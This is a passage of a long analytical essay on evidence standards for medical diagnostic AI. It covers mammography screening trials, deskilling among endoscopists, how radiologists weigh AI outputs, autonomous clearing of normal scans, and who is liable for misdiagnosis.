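The safety net is close to what the FDA described in 1998, a second look after the radiologist's own reading, but it differs in two important ways. The program itself enforced that order by showing no alert until the radiologist had made her decision. Alerts also appeared on only about 1.5% of mammograms, few enough for a radiologist to take each one seriously, whereas the old programs had marked almost every woman's mammogram.

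Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, without recalling more women. But the comparison is weakened because the radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram. If they tended to use it for easier or harder cases, the groups would differ for reasons unrelated to its benefit. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured. The 2025 paper also had no results on interval cancers, so it can't show whether the extra cancers would have surfaced before the next screening.

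Because the number of readers stayed the same in the study, the higher detection rate can't have come from sending some women to two readers and others to one. MASAI, by contrast, had no group in which two radiologists saw Transpara's marks on every mammogram, so nobody can tell how much of its gain came from the marks and how much from the scoring.

### What carries over to other products and other clinics

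Together, the two studies are strong evidence that software can improve mammography in practice. That evidence covers only two products, each used in the procedure that the investigators tested.

In the United States, unlike in Sweden and Germany, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a clinic can't save time by removing a second reader. The relevant comparison there would be one radiologist with Transpara against one without it, which MASAI didn't test. American radiologists also recall far more women. In Lehman's study, they raised a false alarm for about 8.5% of women without cancer, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. The Swedish figures can't show whether software that adds no false alarms among cautious Swedish readers would add some among readers who recall women more freely, or help them to recall fewer.

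A clinic could also buy Transpara and use it differently from how MASAI tested it. It might display the marks but ignore the scores, although MASAI tested the two together. It might also stop sending low-scoring mammograms to any radiologist, which would go well beyond the trial, where at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram.

Another company's software could distribute its scores differently. If it gave a score of 10 to 5% of women instead of 10%, the programme would save more time but send fewer cancers to a second reader. The companies that used Transpara as a predicate in the United States therefore can't assume that a Swedish screening programme would get MASAI's results with their software.

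The results may also not apply to current software, because investigators had to wait two years after the last screening to count the interval cancers, and a manufacturer can release several versions in that time. Newer versions are probably better on average, but the history of CAD is a reason to check. Fenton and colleagues noted in 2007 that R2 had updated its software since their study, and Lehman still found no benefit from CAD eight years later.

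Gains in reader studies sometimes appear in the clinic, but their size doesn't predict whether they will. The 1998 estimate of eight additional cancers per 100 was larger than most modern products' gains in reader studies, and almost none of it appeared in practice. How the clinic uses the software seems to matter at least as much as the size of the earlier gain.

### How few devices have been through such a trial

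Nearly all AI devices have not been tested in a trial like MASAI. In the review described earlier, Lunde and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered prospective trials, and they classed four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve trials had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication.

Most of the 34 trials asked narrower questions than MASAI did:

| Main outcome of the trial | Number of trials |
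|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure | 28 |
| Process, such as how efficiently staff worked | 3 |
| Patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 |

Only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people, and companies sponsored 32 trials. Cardiology had 12 trials for its 126 devices, while radiology had three trials for about eight times as many devices.

The count is probably too low. Lunde and colleagues took most of their links from the FDA's public summaries, which a company writes when it applies for clearance. Such a search could easily miss a trial that starts later in another country, as MASAI did for a product already on the US market. A separate review of the summaries for 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023 found 53 that reported prospective studies, registered or not, but it too found only three that reported patient outcomes. Even if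 the true count were ten times higher, it would cover about 2% of devices.

Lunde and colleagues propose requiring three stages of testing. Before clearance, a company would test its software on varied existing data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several centres that enrols at least 2,000 patients and measures outcomes that matter to them.

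Those numbers might be enough for software for strokes or sepsis, where many patients are seriously ill and the outcome is known within weeks, but they are far too small for cancer screening. About 12 of 2,000 women at a screening clinic would have breast cancer. MASAI included more than 50 times as many women and still couldn't establish whether interval cancers had fallen. Fenton and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably. A single company could hardly run such a study before it had any customers, which is one reason MASAI depended on a national screening programme and public money.

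Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author, told AuntMinnie that a practice should ask the vendor for a trial's registration number and main outcome, and should also ask whether the trial's patients resembled the practice's own and whom the investigators excluded. The team also suggests that insurers pay for these products according to their demonstrated benefit. Medicare, by contrast, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, five years before Fenton's study appeared. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues estimated that the United States was still spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

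## Does the software remain an assistant in daily use?

The third premise of the argument for human oversight is that clinicians keep using the software as an assistant after their hospital has bought it. This requires them to keep forming their own judgements and to use the product only for its labelled purpose. The FDA has little power to make them do either.

### Use beyond the label

The FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell and claim about its product, but LaRocco and colleagues note that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. A company can't advertise triage software as a way to rule out a stroke unless the FDA has authorised that use, but BioWorld points out that clinicians may use medical products outside their labelled purpose.

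Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses often helps patients. They give children drugs tested only on adults, for example, because the alternative may be no treatment. But a doctor who prescribes a drug this way usually knows she is doing it, whereas a hospital can start using diagnostic software in a new way without anyone deciding to.

Suppose a hospital buys triage software that moves suspicious head scans up the queue. After a few months, the night doctors notice that unflagged scans are nearly always normal, and they start sending those patients home before a radiologist has read the scans. The doctors are now using the software to decide who goes home, although the FDA reviewed only how well it sorts a queue.

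### The FDA's letter on stroke software

The FDA has worried about this kind of misuse in software that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain, a common cause of stroke. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for.

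The FDA reminded doctors that software that flags brain scans for possible blocked arteries doesn't provide a diagnosis, and that a patient whose scan it doesn't flag may still have a blockage. Some products don't check every artery in the brain, so doctors need to know which arteries theirs covers.

Judging by its main test, ContaCT, the early product described above, would raise no alert for about 12 of every 100 blockages. A radiologist would still read those scans, but a stroke team that took the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no blockage might stand down before then, and brain tissue dies quickly without blood. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal said that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under time pressure.

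The FDA's letter doesn't state how many hospitals misused the software or how many patients were harmed. It is good evidence that premise 3 can fail, but little evidence of how often it does. The FDA responded mildly, giving advice and saying it was working with manufacturers to inform users. In July 2023 it added a study of how the software performs in practice but left its recommendations unchanged. The agency had funded the study, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*.

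Misusing triage software for diagnosis is especially worrying because companies usually get it cleared on a standalone test, without a reader study to show how well doctors diagnose with it.

### How faster reading can turn review into approval

A radiologist can also follow the label exactly and still stop exercising much judgement. She may open every scan and sign every report, but spend less and less time looking at the images.

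Hospitals often buy software to save time. *Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, a 2025 review, calls shorter reading times a straightforward way to measure efficiency, assuming workload and accuracy stay about the same. But a hospital may well respond to shorter reading times by raising the workload.

In the brain aneurysm experiment described earlier, AI cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. At those speeds, a radiologist could read 60 scans in three hours without the software and 79 with it. If her hospital then makes 79 the target, she can no longer search each scan as thoroughly as before without falling behind. The investigators measured how long readers chose to take, which doesn't show how well they would do if they had to work that fast.

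The software may shorten reading time by saving clerical work, even if doctors check scans just as carefully. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists looked for tumours on CT scans of the liver. When they had to report every lesion, AI cut their median time from 38 seconds to 30. When they had to report only the suspicious ones, it saved one second. Much of the saving may therefore have come from recording harmless lesions faster.

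Time saved on apparently normal scans is more worrying. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, an experiment in Singapore, found that AI saved an average of 18 seconds on cases without cancer and 11 seconds on cases with it. Spending less time on normal scans is efficient when the software is right, but the software also classifies the cancers it misses as normal, so radiologists may hurry past them.

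AI does not always make reading scans faster. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of studies of prostate scans, found that few measured reading time. Among those that did, one reported a fall from 170 seconds to 66, another found almost no change, and a third found slightly slower reading.

### How German radiologists treated mammograms labelled normal

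The best figures from daily practice come from PRAIM, the German screening study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the software had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unlabelled. The investigators couldn't time radiologists who worked without the viewer. Mammograms labelled normal are probably easier to read, so some of the difference would exist without the label.

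The software rated every woman's mammograms but showed the result only to radiologists who used the viewer, so the study also allows a comparison of what happened to "normal" mammograms when radiologists saw the label and when they did not.

| Mammograms that the software rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
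| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

The first two percentages are reassuring, because radiologists who approved whatever the software cleared would have sent far fewer of these women to a consensus conference. However, for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, and the other may have raised many of the doubts that led to a conference.

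The cancer figures are more concerning, because radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and would have found about 36 at the rate in the right-hand column. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20, and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even if radiologists did miss 16 cancers, the software's safety net led to the detection of 204 others.

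Radiologists also often disagreed with the safety net. It showed them 2,233 alerts about mammograms they had just judged normal, and they accepted 1,077 (48%). Premise 3 seems to have held fairly well in this programme, at least for alarms.

The software's role as an assistant may be harder to sustain for mammograms it labels normal. With the viewer, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 of these mammograms. At the average of 39 seconds each, one radiologist would read for about 84 hours to find one cancer.

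### Detection rates in colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping the skills they need to disagree with the software. Researchers call the loss of these skills "deskilling" and have studied it most directly in colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

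| | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy didn't change.

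Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who grow used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI to detect polyps. Their explanation is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully; the investigators had no data on how long each examination took. The largest falls were at the two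 centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did the same in Poland, the 25.3% rate with the software corresponds to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without it. The patients in the second period may therefore have had fewer adenomas. The data also fit an explanation suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, that trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because exposure to AI had lowered the detection rate in the comparison group.

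### Later studies of lost skill

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

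| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed, but the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

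Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. The second study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years with the software in only half of its examination rooms. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the software. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

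Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, but a temporary drop in attention remains possible. They provide little evidence about doctors who have never worked without AI, since even the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference at which the surgeon Nabil Chehade argued that medicine has survived such losses of skill before. Chehade had once worried that surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but the technology improved until they rarely needed to. The comparison is less reassuring for diagnosis, because if a regulator accepts weaker evidence about software on the grounds that a doctor checks it,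 the software's safety depends partly on the doctor's ability to work without it.

### How a hospital could tell that oversight has weakened

A hospital can look for four warning signs, although each has an innocent explanation too.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Clinicians almost never disagree with the software | The software has improved |
| Time per case | Clinicians spend much less time on cases that the software clears | They spend less time typing or measuring |
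| Test cases with wrong outputs | Clinicians accept more of the errors | The new test cases are harder |
| Periodic unaided reading | Clinicians find less disease than they used to | Fewer patients have the disease |

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but a hospital can interpret them only if it knows how often the software is wrong. If only 5% of a product's marks are on cancers, a radiologist who accepts half of all marks is accepting far too many. The hospital should also count overrides of alarms and all-clears separately, since a radiologist may reject many false alarms but never question an all-clear.

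A hospital that looks only at average **time per case** can miss a radiologist who reads quickly and is often wrong. In Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from AI. On X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, the boxes added an average of 4.9 seconds, which looks like more careful reading. But one radiologist took a median of 5 seconds on these, compared with 13 and 15 for the other two. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, the fast reader accepted eight of the boxes and the others accepted one each. This reader was also quick and often wrong without the boxes, so the software wasn't the only problem.

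Reading also speeds up for reasons unrelated to AI. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, which covers older experiments, found that time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session. A hospital should therefore compare cases from similar points in a shift.

Test cases with deliberately wrong software outputs, like those suggested earlier, measure oversight most directly. The hospital can slip them into the normal worklist and remove them before a report reaches anyone's file. Suppose radiologists used to catch 60% of wrong all-clears and now catch 40%. With the same error rates as in the earlier surveillance example, the hospital would need about 38 test cases to detect the change. At one a week each, ten radiologists would read that many in a month. It would take about 65,000 mammograms for 38 wrong all-clears to occur naturally.

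**Periodic unaided reading** shows whether clinicians have kept their skills, but it needs many more cases. To detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, a centre would need about 640 unaided colonoscopies from before the suspected decline and 640 from after it, which is too many for judging individual doctors. Centres may also struggle to find enough unaided examinations. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US Veterans Affairs system, about three quarters said they used detection software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

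Turning the software off can also deprive patients of its benefit. With stored images, the software can instead wait to show its result until the radiologist has recorded her own decision, as PRAIM's safety net did. The hospital then has a record of her unaided decisions, and the patient still gets the second look. Nobody yet knows whether such routines preserve skill. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

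### Liability and the incentive to check

In principle, the threat of a lawsuit gives a radiologist a reason to check the software. She signs the report, so a patient with a missed cancer is likely to blame her. If she used the software outside its labelled purpose, the manufacturer can also point to the warning on the label.

But the threat is remote, while checking takes time on every scan. Suppose she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year and needs an extra 15 seconds on each to check the software properly. That adds up to about 21 hours a year. With the software in the earlier examples, she would see about three wrong all-clears a year. She would catch some of them without the extra checking, and might not hear about the rest for years.

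Liability can also lead a radiologist to agree with the software, as Bernstein's team suspected, because a lawyer could later point to a stored alarm that she dismissed. A patient who has an unnecessary test after a false alarm is less likely to sue than one whose cancer was missed. If she misses a cancer on a scan that the software cleared, she can at least say that the software did not flag it either.

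LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians who should be responsible for harm caused by AI that prescribes drugs. The clinicians assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as health systems and AI companies, than to individuals, but accepted more of it themselves when the system had passed the case to a clinician for review. The survey was about prescribing rather than diagnosis, and courts may not share the clinicians' opinions.

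A radiologist decides how carefully to read a scan, but her hospital decides how many she must read in a shift and whether to test her with incorrect outputs from the software. If only she is held responsible when oversight fails, the hospital has little reason to give her time to check the software's outputs well.

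## Should autonomous software face a higher standard?

If the argument for human oversight is right, autonomous use requires more evidence about the software than assistive use does. The FDA's skin-cancer panel also thought in 2022 that autonomous software should face a higher standard. But the argument's three premises are only partly true, so its conclusion needs a separate defence.

### The case for a higher bar

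When software works autonomously, no clinician can catch its errors before they affect the patient. A clinician's check matters even if it usually adds little. In the earlier example, the clinician did not reduce total misses while the software worked well, but when a new camera doubled the software's misses to 20 in 100, she cut the total to 16. Autonomous software therefore needs either a wider margin of accuracy or some other way to catch its failures.

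A software fault also repeats at every site. A radiologist who often misses one kind of tumour affects only the few thousand women whose mammograms she reads each year. If an update cuts a product's sensitivity from 90% to 85% at 100 hospitals that each see 60 cancers a year, the product will miss 300 more cancers a year. The fault can also affect the same patient twice, because software that overlooked her tumour at one screening may overlook it at the next, when a different radiologist might have seen it. Once someone finds the fault, however, the company can correct it everywhere within days, which nobody can do with radiologists' habits.

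Patients can't check the result either. This is the weakest of the arguments, since a patient couldn't have checked a radiologist's reading any better.

### The case for an equal bar

If clinicians catch few of the software's errors, inaccurate assistive software is nearly as dangerous as inaccurate autonomous software. Regulators should then ask for the same standalone evidence for both, by raising the standard for assistive products rather than lowering it for autonomous ones.

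Figures from practice give this view some support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the positive results were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Either way, the software's result was the final diagnosis for the great majority of patients, so its accuracy mattered a great deal.

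Autonomous performance is also easier to measure, because the software's output is the result the patient receives. A large gap between the standards for autonomous and assistive software gives companies an incentive to add a clinician who merely signs off on the output.

Autonomous and assistive software should probably have to provide the same evidence of accuracy. But autonomous software also needs evidence that assistive software can partly do without, such as what happens to patients whose images the software can't read and who will notice a disease it doesn't look for. Assistive software needs a reader study instead.

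### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI model

A clinician improves diagnosis only if she and the software together do better than the software alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023). The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's estimated probability of disease, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

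The model had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the model never received, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard, so they had useful information that the model lacked. A statistical formula that combined their unaided estimates with the model's reached an AUC of 0.88. The radiologists couldn't combine the information effectively themselves, and seeing the model's estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average.

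Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight. They described each radiologist's final estimate with this equation:

Log odds after seeing the AI = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × her own log odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, while the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88.

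Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output with a likelihood ratio of 9, independent of her evidence. Her odds should rise to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. With the estimated weights, she would reach only about 34%.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, a faint shadow leads the radiologist to estimate 50%, and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI seems to confirm her suspicion, so she raises her estimate. But the AI analysed the same shadow and rated it less suspicious than she did, which may be a reason to lower her estimate. On average, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's were between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would have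 lowered them. The AI improved their performance when it was confident that disease was absent and worsened it when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Someone can undervalue good advice over hundreds of cases and still be misled by a particular bad output, so this finding need not conflict with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions too readily. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI too little weight, though they gave it more when they believed it was more accurate. Agarwal's AI model dates from 2019, so a current one might outperform the average radiologist by more, and radiologists who ignored it would then miss a larger gain in accuracy.

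### When a pair does worse than its better member

The same pattern appears outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review mentioned earlier, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better.

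In one study in the review, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

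When both kinds of error in a yes-or-no diagnosis are equally bad, a clinician improves on the software only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it. The embolism study gives a rough idea of how often overrides are right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't found, both the radiologists and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Most of these overrides could have been wrong, but the real share of wrong overrides might be much lower because treatment can clear a clot within weeks and not every patient has a second scan.

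Newer trials have found that language models help doctors diagnose, but have not shown that doctors improve on the AI working alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those using ordinary reference sources diagnosed 75% of cases correctly. Clinicians who worked with a customised GPT system scored 85% if the system's assessment came first and 82% if their own did. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it.

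Clinicians and software do better together when a formula combines their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of either kind because people and models made different mistakes. In a 2026 study of fetal brain scans, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the software was 97% accurate and senior clinicians were 96.8% accurate. Weighting the two equally gave 98.1%, but the comparison used only 100 selected cases, so a gain of about one point means little.

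Such a formula would be awkward to regulate. A clinician examines every patient, so the use isn't autonomous as defined here, but the formula's result determines the final decision, even if she disagrees.

### Dividing the cases

Another option is to give each case to either the software or the clinician. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, has proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Clinicians would see the AI's output only when they were unsure.

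Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists for airspace opacity, a hazy area on a chest X-ray, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. Even if a miss costs far more, radiologists should read only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. However, the calculation covers one condition at a time, and a patient whose X-ray shows no opacity might still have a broken rib.

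Software that clears only the scans it is confident are normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists, can be useful even if it is worse than a radiologist overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective mammography study in which software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, while the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%. When the software cleared the mammograms it was confident were normal and assisted radiologists with the others, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. Software that takes only the easy cases should therefore be judged by how many of the patients it clears are sick, rather than by its overall accuracy.

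### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested this in a working screening programme. Each of the 31,301 women had her images assessed separately in two ways, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the first, two radiologists read them without AI. In the second, Transpara, the product used in MASAI, scored them from 1 to 10. Images scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

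The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, an increase too large to meet the trial's criterion for recalls. Among the 19,917 women whom the software cleared, ordinary reading found 11 cancers, or one in about 1,800. These figures don't include cancers that both strategies missed.

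The threshold and product greatly affect how many cancers go unread. The table compares AITIC with two studies that applied software to old mammograms. The first, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, is Norwegian. In the second, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, to 114,229 mammograms from California.

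| Study | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them that radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) |
| AITIC | 64% | 11 of 198 (5.6%) |
| California, threshold of 0.20 | 75% | 141 of 716 (19.7%) |
| California, threshold of 0.05 | 36% | 30 of 716 (4.2%) |

Two programmes that each clear about 70% of mammograms could differ tenfold in the share of detectable cancers they miss. So a regulator would have to authorise a particular product at a particular threshold, rather than the general practice of clearing low-risk scans.

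Bernstein and colleagues also count how many of the cancers that the software clears would have been caught by radiologists. At the 0.20 threshold, Mirai cleared 223 women with cancer, but radiologists had missed 82 of them too, so automation would have added 141 missed cancers. It would also have spared 5,803 healthy women a recall. With fewer mammograms to read, radiologists might find more of the cancers they now miss. If they found 30% more of those in the remaining mammograms, the added misses would fall to 121 at the higher threshold and disappear at the lower one. The 30% figure is hypothetical, so it should not be a basis for authorising a product.

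### Clearing chest X-rays without a radiologist

Chest X-rays are harder to clear safely because they can show dozens of diseases. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product silently at five British hospital sites for a year. It called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal, and experts identified 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but a patient who receives an automated normal report would want to know the rate among X-rays the software called normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

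A Danish study of 1,961 patients, which RSNA describes, shows how much a stricter threshold reduces the work software can take over. Software set to catch 99.9% of abnormal X-rays could clear only 24.5% of the normal ones, compared with 52.7% at 98.0% sensitivity. When the investigators set the software's sensitivity equal to that of the radiologists' reports, at 87.2%, it missed about twice as many critical findings as the reports did, so equal sensitivity doesn't guarantee equal safety.

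*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. That conclusion is too strong, because only two of the studies were prospective and the reviewers judged five to have a high risk of bias. In one study from India, the software cleared 99.8% of X-rays but missed a third of the abnormal ones. The most impressive result came from the reviewers' own group, which reported 290 misses and no false alarms among more than 575,000 X-rays.

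### Three benchmarks for autonomous software

A company could compare its software with **the average clinician**. This standard is fairly easy to test, and Agarwal's model would probably pass, but patients of the best radiologists would be worse off if their clinic switched to it. The company could also easily manipulate the comparison through its choice of threshold. In the 2023 Danish study mentioned in connection with ChestLink, software detected far more abnormal chest X-rays than the radiologists' reports did, but its specificity was 28%, compared with 91.8% for the reports. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the investigators warned that the comparison wasn't meaningful, because radiologists have to balance missed abnormalities against false alarms.

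**The best available care** is a stricter benchmark, and it separates two effects that AITIC's headline result combines. The AI strategy found 30 more cancers overall, but all of the cancers it detected were in mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help, while the autonomous part only missed cancers. If two radiologists had also read the cleared mammograms with AI, they might have found up to 11 more, but this would have taken almost 40,000 extra readings. A programme with too few radiologists may reasonably decide against the extra readings, but a regulator should still see the gain from assistance and the loss from automation separately.

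Many patients don't get the best care, so for them, software should be compared with the care they would otherwise receive rather than the best care. Suppose 100 people have diabetic eye disease, and only half would see a specialist, who would find 95% of cases, or about 48. If a clinic tests all 100 with software that finds 87% of cases, it detects 87. But among the 50 who would have seen the specialist, the software finds about 44 cases instead of 48, so the clinic should keep sending those patients to the specialist.

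This last benchmark is the best of the three because it measures whether the software makes its actual patients better or worse off. It is also the hardest to apply nationally, since the alternatives differ between clinics, and it could allow poor software to remain in use indefinitely where health services are poor. A regulator could limit both problems by restricting the intended use to patients without good access to specialists, setting a minimum sensitivity, and reviewing the comparison as ordinary care improves. In breast screening, for example, ordinary care increasingly includes a radiologist who uses AI.

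### Who is liable when no clinician reads the case

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue her for negligence, but when software makes the diagnosis autonomously, there is no human reader to sue. A doctor might be liable for testing the wrong patient or ignoring a positive result, and a clinic for taking bad photographs, but if the software wrongly clears a good image, the obvious defendant is the manufacturer. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it, and the maker of IDx-DR has said that it does.

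A patient may still struggle to win a lawsuit, because a court might find no defect in software that misses cases no more often than its label states. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen it and taken precautions. They studied British and European regulation outside medicine, and propose keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible while giving developers duties that match their knowledge and control. In diagnosis, that reasoning puts much of the burden on the manufacturer, because a family doctor's office can't examine or retrain a neural network.

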